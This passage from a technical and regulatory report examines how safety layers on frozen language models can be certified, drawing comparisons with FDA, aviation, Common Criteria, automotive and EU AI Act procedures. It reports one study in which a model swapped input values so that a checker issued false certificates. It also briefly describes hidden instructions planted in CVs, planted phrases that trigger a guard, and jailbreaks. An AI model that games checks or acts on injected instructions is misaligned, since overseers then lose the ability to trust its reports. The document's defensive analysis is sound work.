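subject to: error on the old task ≤ δ for every weight setting in T

In the simplest version, T gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. After later training, a program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. The guarantee holds whatever data and training method the developer used, even if an attacker supplied the data.

To check a region, the program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. This method is fast, but the ranges it computes are often too wide. If a later step subtracts that product from itself, the true answer is always 0, but treating the two ranges as independent gives anything from −0.4 to 0.4. This overestimate grows with the network's depth and width, so the early layers of a deep network may have their weights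 confined to ranges so narrow that they are effectively frozen.

The requirement concerns all future inputs to the old task, but the program can check only a sample. With N examples, the worst error it finds on the sample must be at most

δ − √[ln(1/β) / 2N]

to give a confidence of 1 − β. For 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A developer who wants to guarantee at most 10 per cent errors must therefore show at most 6.1 per cent on the sample for every weight setting in the region.

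The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified throughout was small, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer for recognising handwritten digits. For photographs they used ResNet18, a standard image network, but retrained only its last layer after the first task. In their experiments with language models, a frozen model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the certificate covered the single linear layer that then classified the text as hate speech or not. The paper says the method can in principle accommodate models of any size, but these experiments don't show a useful certificate for the weights of a whole language model.

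They are still relevant to safety layers, because a linear classifier on a frozen model's representations is much like a probe. A developer could certify a probe for one kind of harmful content, retrain it on a second kind, and keep a proven minimum accuracy on the first. The proof assumes that the representations stay the same, so the guarantee would no longer hold after the kind of base-model update that damaged the probes in Duan's experiments. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so individual answers can still change.

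Staying inside the region can make it hard for a network to learn anything new. In one test with handwritten digits, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used examples of that task to decide which weights to leave free, but developers don't always know what the next update will be for.

The edit certificates in *BlockCert* are much weaker, despite the similar name. Andric reduced the output of one component of TinyLlama to 33 per cent of its normal size and tested the result on 24 prompts. The original model refused none of the 12 harmful prompts, and the edited one refused 3. The edited model still answered essentially all 12 harmless prompts properly, according to a program that looked for certain phrases.

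The certificate records the edit, the results and a hash of the prompts, so that other people can repeat the test. Andric says that such certificates provide no guarantee for unseen inputs. Twelve prompts are also too few to rule out serious damage, because a model that mishandled a fifth of all harmless prompts would still get all 12 right about 7 per cent of the time.

### A statistical guarantee for the guard

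Even without a proof that covers every input, a developer can bound how often a guard model makes mistakes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner did this for five guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026). They froze each guard, fine-tuned a small adapter on labelled examples and calculated an upper limit on the error rate for new examples from the same source.

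The difficulty is that a guard may do well on its training examples by memorising them. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this by adding a penalty for complexity. The idea is clearest in a simpler bound of the same family. If k bits are enough to describe the adapter, there are at most 2^k adapters of that kind, and with 95 per cent confidence all of them satisfy

true error ≤ measured error + √[(k · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n]

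where n is the number of examples. An adapter that needs 800,000 bits gets a penalty of 96 percentage points even with 300,567 examples, so the bound is worthless. With 80 bits, the penalty is 1 point for the same examples and 19 points for only 792.

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but the size of the adapter matters in the same way. Their smallest adapters learn one number per layer, which all the adapted parts of that layer share. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard with 32 layers, they store each number in 2 bits and add one 16-bit scale for the whole adapter, for a total of 80 bits. The frozen guard doesn't count towards this total because its weights were fixed before anyone drew the examples. Freezing the guard therefore contributes to the mathematical guarantee, which it doesn't do in most other safety layers.

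On BeaverTails, the largest of the four datasets, the certified limits for these small adapters were between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent, depending on the guard. Ordinary LoRA adapters needed 0.8 to 28 million bits, and their certified limit was 100 per cent. But the small adapters' error rate on test examples was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. A developer with enough labelled data could instead set some aside for testing and use the simpler margin from the previous section, which is 3.9 points for 1,000 examples. The PAC-Bayes method is mainly useful when labelled data are scarce, because it uses the same examples for training and the certificate.

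The certificate covers the guard's judgements on answers from one system. It holds only while the base model's weights, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the way it picks tokens and the mix of users' prompts stay the same. If any of them changes, the developer must calculate a new limit from new examples. Attackers who invent a new kind of jailbreak also change the mix of prompts, and they won't tell the developer.

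An overall error rate also combines missed dangers with false positives. If 1 in 100 answers is harmful, a guard that never blocks anything has an error rate of 1 per cent. A useful certificate for a safety layer would need a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

### A fixed checker with interchangeable models

For some tasks, ordinary software can decide whether an answer is right. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), language models propose designs in five fields, including electrical filters, drones and drug particles. A program with no machine learning calculates whether each design satisfies the relevant equations. If it doesn't, the program reports which requirement failed and by how much, and the model tries again. The process can end with a certified design, a finding that the goal is impossible, or no verdict.

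Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid design for 26 of 50 achievable goals without the checker and 44 with it. In the six remaining failures, the system timed out twice, the model stopped without a verdict three times, and the system wrongly declared the goal impossible once. Vyas and Stoev repeated the evaluation with Llama 3.3 70B, an unrelated model, and concluded that the share of achievable goals certified depends on how capable the model is. In the final version of the system, neither model obtained a certificate for any of 25 impossible goals.

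An earlier version of the checker issued false certificates. In one example, the model had to verify that two stars with masses 36 and 29 times the Sun's had a chirp mass, a quantity astronomers calculate from the two masses, of 50. The true value is 28.1. The model could replace the masses with two others whose chirp mass is 50, and the checker would approve the calculation even though it no longer used the original masses. This kind of substitution worked in 10 of 15 attempts.

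Vyas and Stoev fixed the problem by having the checker read the masses from the goal and calculate the result itself, so the model could no longer supply either. They then found no false certificates in 80 trials, some of them with a deliberate fault in the checker. Eighty trials alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent, but the main argument is that the model can't falsify these values because the design gives it no way to enter them.

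The same rule applies to safety layers. A program that checks the doses recommended by the pharmacy's assistant should read a child's weight from the form the parent filled in. If the assistant supplies the weight, a wrong weight can let a dangerous dose pass.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the equations the checker uses. Vyas and Stoev point out that a drug formulation can satisfy the standard theory of how particles clump together and still fail in the laboratory, because the theory omits some forces.

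### What each guarantee covers

The robot filter and the fixed checker are the only methods here whose guarantees survive a change of base model. In both, fixed code controls the final step, and the proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model's proposals. Aircraft engineers use a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance. But neither proof covers usefulness, so a developer who replaces the base model still has to test whether the robot finishes its tasks or the model proposes any good designs for the checker to certify.

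| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot filter (Hu and colleagues) | The combination, but only for collisions between the gripper and one obstacle | Correct detection, complete ellipsoids and an accurate equation of motion | Still holds |
| Limits on weights (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | The retrained part, for average accuracy on the old task | The same kind of inputs as before, and every weight within its limits | Lapses if the frozen part changes |
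| Edit certificate (Andric) | The edited base model, on the 24 prompts tested | The same model, prompts and software | Lapses |
| Error limit for a guard (Lamb and colleagues) | The layer, for its average error | The same base model, settings and mix of prompts | Lapses until the developer calculates a new limit |
| Fixed checker (Vyas and Stoev) | The combination, but only for designs marked as certified | Correct equations, and fixed inputs that the model can't alter | Still holds |

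## How do other industries approve changes to certified products?

Manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft, security products and cars often change products that a regulator has already approved. Repeating every test after each change would take too long, so each industry has procedures for reusing earlier evidence. These procedures all depend on some form of change-impact analysis, in which the manufacturer works out which earlier findings a change could affect, possibly including findings about parts that stay the same.

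### Medical devices: approving a change in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including AI software that reads scans or monitors patients' vital signs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For most AI devices, the application is a 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

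Since December 2022, federal law has offered an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. The law allows plans for many kinds of device, and the FDA has written separate guidance for those that use AI. After a draft in April 2023, it published the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and the current version (2025) in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. Both final versions recommend the same three parts for a plan, and the details below come from the 2024 text.

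The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends limiting the description to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also states how often updates will come, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the collection of new data, the retraining of the model, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will receive and learn about the update. A table links each change to the methods that apply to it. The tests should cover the entire device where the change could affect it, and compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison with the original, a device could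 get steadily worse. If each update could be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lose 10 points even though each passed.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A developer who adds five guard models one at a time needs to assess the combined effect because the total false-positive rate can be too high even if each guard's rate is acceptable.

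A change qualifies for a plan only if it keeps the device within its intended use and aims to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, or make it work with another brand of scanner. It might also improve the device for a group of patients in the original population for whom it had too little data. The FDA judges each plan by the device's risks, so it may accept a change for one product and reject the same change for another.

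If a change isn't in the plan, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application. A listed change will probably need one too if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. Releasing the change without that application generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, but it may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

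Changing the plan itself generally requires another application. A manufacturer can use a shorter application, the Special 510(k), to amend an existing plan but not to set one up (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

### The FDA's example of a patient monitor

One example in the guidance is a hypothetical program for intensive care units. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the program's sensitivity (the share of real episodes that set off the alarm) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

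The guidance uses letters for the numbers. If the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is 3 percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that the retrained model detects at least 87 per cent of episodes. Suppose it detects 89 per cent in the test. Taking the original 90 per cent as exact, the lower end of an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.89 − 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / n)

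where n is the number of episodes in the test. With 1,000 episodes, the result is 87.1 per cent and the model passes. With 200 episodes, it is 84.7 per cent and the same model fails, because the test is too small to rule out a larger loss.

The FDA describes two possible outcomes. In one, the retrained model sounds significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases it without a new application. In the other, the false-alarm rate and sensitivity stay the same, but the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

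In other examples from the guidance, manufacturers must keep just as strictly to what they specified beforehand. A program that analyses skin lesions can run on new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's requirements, but a version for patients instead of healthcare providers needs a new application. A retrained program for ventilator settings also needs a new application if the manufacturer checked it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, even though the plan listed the retraining.

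Suppose the maker of the patient monitor leaves the model unchanged but adds a filter that silences alarms it classifies as false. If the filter wrongly silences 4 per cent of the real alarms, sensitivity falls to 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4 per cent, which is below the limit of 87 per cent. The FDA judges a change by its effect on the device's safety and effectiveness, and does not exempt changes that leave the model's weights alone. The manufacturer could use a plan to avoid a new application only if the plan described the filter and the FDA had accepted it.

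*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices in the EU, where the AI Act already allows something similar. It points out that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies for approval. This limit matters for safety layers because developers often add them in response to attacks that nobody foresaw. A plan would be more useful for regularly retraining an existing guard model. The developer could say in advance where it will get examples of new attacks, how many of them the guard must catch and how many harmless requests the guard may block.

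*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The protocol also required comparing the new version with the previous one within separate groups of patients, which guards against an update that helps the average patient but harms a minority.

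### How many devices have a plan?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), though published counts differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 (16.7 per cent) of 168 devices authorised in 2024.

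The second study counted 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024 alone. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 in all data up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years, including 2024. Inconsistent public records probably explain part of the difference, because the FDA's database and the devices' own summaries did not match for 9 of the 34.

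The summaries also omit details a hospital might want. Eglovitch reports that 72 per cent of plans had all four elements the researchers looked for, including a protocol and an impact assessment. In the radiology study, no public summary described continuous monitoring or the drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA this information privately, but outsiders can't check it.

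### Aircraft: credit for reused components

An aircraft contains many programs from different suppliers, and some of them are used in several aircraft. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) gives operating systems, software libraries and communications protocols as examples. In December 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *AC 20-148*, a procedure for carrying evidence about such programs from one project to the next. The FAA presents it as one acceptable way to obtain credit for reuse, but not the only one.

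The procedure relies on DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, which lists objectives such as showing that tests cover every requirement. The component's developer states whether it has met each objective fully, partly or not at all. The integrator, which is the company that builds the component into a larger system, has to complete the rest. The developer also gives the integrator a data sheet listing the component's functions, limits and interfaces. The FAA first accepts the component as part of a real project. On the next project, the integrator can reuse the credit for fully met objectives, as long as it uses the component in the same way. It still has to test the component on its own hardware and with the surrounding programs.

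A base model could have a similar table. For example, the developer might get full credit for showing that a specific weight file produced specific test results, but only partial credit for how the model refuses dangerous requests, since the system prompt and filters also affect refusals. A company that adds a filter would then know which tests it had to finish. Most system cards don't divide up the work this way.

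Aircraft makers also run several programs on one shared computer, which is called integrated modular avionics. The standard for it is DO-297, and the FAA's list of guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, includes a circular on using it. Under DO-297, the authority can accept a system in stages: first the computer and its operating system, then each application, then the combination, and finally the installation in an aircraft. The standard has separate tasks for changing a part and for reusing it elsewhere. Acceptance at an early stage counts towards the final approval but does not by itself permit an aircraft to fly.

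The method works because the operating system gives each application its own memory and a fixed share of processing time. If the program for the cabin lights crashes or gets stuck, it can't slow down the one that measures fuel. Engineers call this separation robust partitioning. Once they have demonstrated it, they can change the lighting program without repeating all the tests of the fuel program, though they still have to check the connections between them.

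Safety layers rarely have such a clean separation from the base model. Even a guard model on its own server can affect the base model's later answers, because its refusals become part of the conversation. An in-path adapter has no separation at all. Under the aviation approach, the base model could keep some certification credit when a developer adds a separate guard, but the developer would have to repeat the tests of the combined system.

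### Run-time assurance: a simple monitor for a complex function

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a complex program that they can't fully verify. ASTM International's technical standard F3269 covers this method. The complex program controls the aircraft in normal conditions. A much simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe range of positions and speeds. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly and can accept weaker evidence about the complex program.

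The collision-avoidance system on some F-16 fighters works similarly, except that the complex and unpredictable part is usually the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, and then the pilot takes over again.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. If an aircraft is descending at v metres per second, the backup takes t seconds to respond and it then slows the descent by a metres per second every second, the aircraft loses

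v · t + v² / 2a

metres before it levels out. At 50 metres per second, with t = 1 and a = 20, this is 112.5 metres. A monitor that always switches at 120 metres would just be in time. Now suppose the manufacturer installs a new version of the complex program that sometimes descends at 80 metres per second. The aircraft then needs 240 metres, and the old threshold is much too low. The monitor and the backup work exactly as before, but the tests behind the threshold assumed a slower descent.

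Independence matters because a fault that affects both the complex program and its monitor can let a dangerous error go undetected. If the program makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of these errors, an undetected error occurs about once in 10 million hours. But if both rely on one altimeter that gives a false reading every 100,000 hours, and that reading causes both to fail, dangerous errors go undetected about 100 times as often, even if each part works well on its own. Engineers therefore look for shared sensors, power supplies and software. They also check that the complex program can't block the monitor by using up the computer's processing time.

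A guard model is less trustworthy than this kind of monitor because it is a complex network that nobody can fully verify. A probe also depends on the base model's activations, much as the monitor in the example depends on the altimeter. Fine-tuning the base model could therefore make the model more dangerous and, as Duan's experiments suggest, weaken the probe at the same time. A guard model that reads only text avoids this dependence, but it may have learned from similar data and share the base model's blind spots.

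Even a perfect monitor needs tests of its connections to the rest of the system. It must cover everything that can cause harm, including text for the user and calls to outside tools. It must also act in time, which Anthropic's prototype failed to do because of a programming error. The fallback must be safe whenever it takes over, including halfway through an agent's task.

### Security products: minor and major changes

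Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the product's protective functions, the threats they should resist and the conditions of use. A laboratory evaluates the product against this document. A national certification body then issues a certificate for that version only, so even a small patch creates a version the certificate doesn't cover.

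The scheme deals with this problem through a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an impact analysis report that describes every change since the certified version and identifies the evaluation evidence each one affects. The developer also updates that evidence and argues that the overall effect on security assurance is minor or major. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public record without another full evaluation. If it decides that the effect is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier results that the changes don't affect.

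The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is minor or major. Rewriting thousands of lines of a firewall's help pages may be minor, while changing one line in the program that checks passwords may be major. Several minor changes can also have a major effect together, so the report compares the new version with the certified one.

A developer who adds a filter as a new security function would normally have to change the security target, and the certification body would probably treat the change as major. If the filter is a separate product outside the certified product's boundary, the certificate can remain valid, but it doesn't cover the filter or the combination. A customer therefore has to check where the developer drew the boundary.

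The procedure for minor changes also doesn't include a new search for weaknesses, so the evidence that the product resists attacks still dates from the original evaluation, even if attackers have since invented new methods. This is a serious gap for language models, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. A certification body could correctly find that an update has only a minor effect on a chatbot, even though new jailbreaks had already made the chatbot unsafe.

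### Cars: updates and parts made for unknown vehicles

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording software updates to approved types. The authority or its technical service assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

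For each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether it could affect any approved system, such as the brakes or the steering, and record its reasons. It must also identify the cars that will receive the update and confirm that the update is compatible with their hardware and software. If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Other updates can go ahead under the manufacturer's own procedures.

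A car manufacturer might add a filter to a camera-based emergency braking system to prevent braking for shadows. The network that interprets the camera's images would stay the same, but the filter could also stop the car from braking for a pedestrian in dark clothes. The manufacturer would have to treat the filter as a change that could affect an approved system.

Regulation 156 also provides for an identification number for the software relevant to each approval, and the number changes when an update affects that approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the records. Ristea and Mavroudis's test of model names showed that users of commercial language models have no identifier as reliable.

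Car makers also buy parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicles will use them. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to meet the requirements that follow from them. The company that installs the part must check these assumptions for each vehicle.

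For example, the supplier of a chip may assume that another component will restart it within 20 milliseconds if it freezes. If the restart takes 50 milliseconds in a particular car, the car maker can show that the extra delay is harmless, change the car or ask the supplier to change the chip. The supplier's tests are still valid, but they don't show that the chip is safe in this car until somebody resolves the difference.

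A guard model sold for use with many base models is like such a chip. Its developer could state which languages it tested, how long a message can be and whether the system must hold back an answer until the guard has finished checking it. A probe's developer would also have to name the exact version of the base model. If Hindi wasn't among the tested languages, a customer using the guard for Hindi messages would know that more tests were needed. But the developer can't list an assumption it hasn't noticed, such as the one that probably made CAST's gate fail on mathematics problems.

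### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence reused | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The FDA authorises the plan, then the manufacturer applies it | The original authorisation and the agreed test methods | A significant change outside the plan, or a listed change made in a different way |
| Reusable aviation component | The FAA, for each aircraft project | Objectives that the component's developer has fully met | A change to the component or its use that affects those objectives |
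| Integrated modular avionics | The FAA, in stages | Acceptance of unaffected computers and applications | A change that affects other applications or the separation between them |
| Run-time assurance | The aviation authority | Evidence about the monitor, switch and backup | A change to any of these, or to the conditions they assume |
| Common Criteria assurance continuity | The certification body, after reading the developer's report | Laboratory results that the change doesn't affect | A major effect on security assurance |
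| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer first, then the authority if an approved system is affected | The existing type approval | An effect on an approved system that an extension can't cover |
| Safety element out of context | The company that builds the vehicle | The supplier's evidence about the part | A false assumption that affects safety |

### Where language models are different

These procedures rely on someone being able to describe what the product should do. The patient monitor should detect instability, and doctors can decide afterwards whether a patient was unstable. A braking system must meet set stopping distances. A general chatbot has no complete specification, because people use it for legal questions, poetry, programming and many other purposes, and they often disagree about the best answer. Its developer can test for some known faults but can't list all the behaviour an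 update has to preserve.

This makes change-impact analysis difficult for layers that act inside the base model. An engineer who changes a car's lighting software can trace its connections and show that none leads to the brakes. Arif and colleagues' learned prefix can influence every later token, so its developer can't rule out an effect on answers about any subject. A guard model that only passes or blocks answers is easier to analyse, at least within a single exchange.

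Language models also accept open-ended inputs, and some users deliberately search for requests that weren't in the test. Even after passing a test with a million prompts, the developer may be unable to estimate how often future attacks will succeed. The patient monitor receives only a few kinds of signal, and patients don't try to deceive it. A confidence interval from 1,000 episodes is useful as long as future patients resemble those in the test. Common Criteria does consider attackers, but a smart card accepts a limited set of commands, so its evaluators have far fewer inputs to search.

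Medical regulators are still working out how to handle these difficulties. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI, which produces new text or images. In March 2026, the agency gave RecovryAI's generative program for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which does not authorise its sale. The Research Service notes that such programs may perform differently in different settings and produce false content. Some people have proposed regulating them more like healthcare providers than devices. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of generative programs, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

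A developer can make the older procedures more useful by limiting what the product does. If the pharmacy's assistant answers only questions about the doses of 200 non-prescription medicines, and customers enter age and weight on a form, pharmacists can write down the correct answers and test all the important combinations. They can then measure how many correct answers a new filter blocks, just as the maker of the patient monitor can measure how many real alarms its filter silences. If the assistant accepts any question in free text, pharmacists can test only a sample of the possible questions.

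## Does the law treat a new safety layer as a new AI product?

In the European Union, whether a new safety layer counts as a new AI product depends mainly on the system that receives it. Keeping the base model's weights frozen does not by itself determine the answer. Adding a filter to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, can require the company to assess the system again. Adding the same filter to a general-purpose model almost never makes the company the legal provider of a new model.

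### High-risk systems and "substantial modification"

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on sale or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". To count, the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43(4), the system must then "undergo a new conformity assessment procedure".

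The provider often carries out this assessment itself. Of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors, called notified bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. A vendor of recruitment software would repeat its own checks without having to wait for a notified body.

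Suppose such a vendor discovers that some applicants hide instructions to the model in white text on their CVs. It adds a guard model that rejects those CVs and leaves the ranking model frozen. The tool's purpose hasn't changed, but the guard also rejects 1 per cent of honest CVs overall and 5 per cent of honest CVs produced with translation software, because the software leaves odd formatting behind. The system may no longer meet the requirements on accuracy or bias. If the first assessment didn't foresee the guard, the vendor has probably made a substantial modification.

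The law is less clear if the guard makes hardly any mistakes. The Act refers to changes that "affect" compliance, which arguably includes improvements. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, suggests otherwise. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reduces the guide's test to a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, adds a hazard or increases an existing risk, and makes further protection necessary. A layer that only lowered risk would not count as substantial under this test, but few layers only lower risk, because almost any filter wrongly blocks some people.

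Even when a change is substantial, under the Blue Guide the provider need not repeat tests or rewrite documents about aspects the change doesn't affect. The recruitment vendor could keep its records of where the ranking model's training data came from, but it would have to measure again how often qualified applicants reach the shortlist and whether that rate differs between groups. If the vendor had instead put a LoRA adapter inside the ranking model, it could reuse much less, because the adapter might change the score of every CV.

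### Changes foreseen in the first assessment

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A frozen model doesn't continue to learn, so this exception may not apply to it. But the phrase "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) applies to every high-risk system, which gives the provider of a frozen model a similar option.

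The recruitment vendor could have written in its first assessment that it might add a guard against hidden instructions and retrain it monthly. It would also have had to set limits, such as the guard rejecting at most 1 per cent of honest CVs in any group of applicants. This arrangement resembles the FDA's change control plans. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment takes more work but leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

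Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that adds its own safety filter to a certified diagnostic program could therefore become responsible for the program's conformity assessment. The original provider must supply the information and technical access that the hospital reasonably needs, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

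Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system, which would include most vendors of guard models, must also agree in writing what information and help they will give. The Digital Omnibus added breaches of these duties to the offences that can lead to fines.

### Systems already on the market

The Digital Omnibus moves the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and clarifies how they apply to older systems. A system already on the market when its date arrives stays outside the Act's high-risk rules unless it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. If the provider sold one unit before the date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

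Recital 177 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Adding a safety layer could therefore bring an old system under the high-risk rules for the first time. Suppose a vendor first sold its recruitment tool in 2026 and adds a safety layer in 2028. If the layer counts as a significant change, the vendor has to assess the whole tool, including its ranking model. Because nobody has formally assessed that model before, the vendor would have no earlier results to reuse.

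This gives vendors a reason to add planned safety layers before December 2027. After that date, a vendor of an old system has a reason to leave out a useful filter, contrary to the law's purpose. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating that a layer shown to lower risk is not a significant change.

### What CERRE would count

The definition in the Act comes with no list of examples. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidance should sort changes according to where they occur:

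- in the model, for example through fine-tuning
- in the rest of the system, for example new tools or a revised system prompt
- in the safeguards
- in the organisation around the system, for example in who supervises it

The list covers changes that *may* alter a system's risk and so affect compliance. Its entry for safeguards includes reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds. A provider would still have to judge each case, but because the list includes safeguards, a company can't treat a guard model as outside the assessed system merely because it runs on a separate server.

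Such a change can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score applicants need for the shortlist. Nobody has changed any code or training data, but the system's risk profile may shift. Moving a guard model's threshold is the same kind of change. Shire and Kim's probes, for example, still missed many harmful prompts after a new threshold had corrected their false-positive rate.

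In another example, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward, with tight alarm limits for those A rated high-risk and looser limits for the rest, to avoid giving nurses too many alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

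The maker of A retrains it on newer data, under a plan that the first assessment covered, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, this change is probably not a substantial modification. But the makers of B and C tested their products with the old ratings. If A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150, C watches 50 patients less closely. C's performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

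A safety layer could start the same chain. Suppose the hospital adds a filter that withholds A's rating when a patient's record looks incomplete. If C treats a missing rating as a low one, the patients the hospital knows least about get the loosest monitoring, even though the filter works as designed. CERRE does not resolve who is legally required to reassess what in such a chain, and asks the Commission to address the question. The Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale are relevant because they require providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where appropriate.

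CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the reassessment rules so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. It also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of the combined effect of small changes, which could otherwise add up unnoticed. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. They would benefit from a narrow definition of which changes require reassessment, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. Periodic checks, which the FDA and Common Criteria already use, would work against such companies' interests.

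The Commission has promised its own guidelines on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the AI Office was drafting several sets of guidelines during the year, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists this one. CERRE still described it as forthcoming in June, and no final version appears to have come out by early October.

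The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a nearly identical definition of substantial modification, so guidance on it may indicate how the definition will be applied to AI. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the test was whether a software update opens new routes for attackers, enables new attack scenarios or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A similar test for AI would suit guard models fairly well, since a guard can itself be attacked. An attacker might plant a phrase in a shared document so that the guard blocks everyone who asks about it.

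### Can the layer itself be a regulated "safety component"?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, if that product needs a third-party assessment. The Digital Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component, so a component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", whether to people or property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, and functions that serve only user assistance, convenience or performance don't count.

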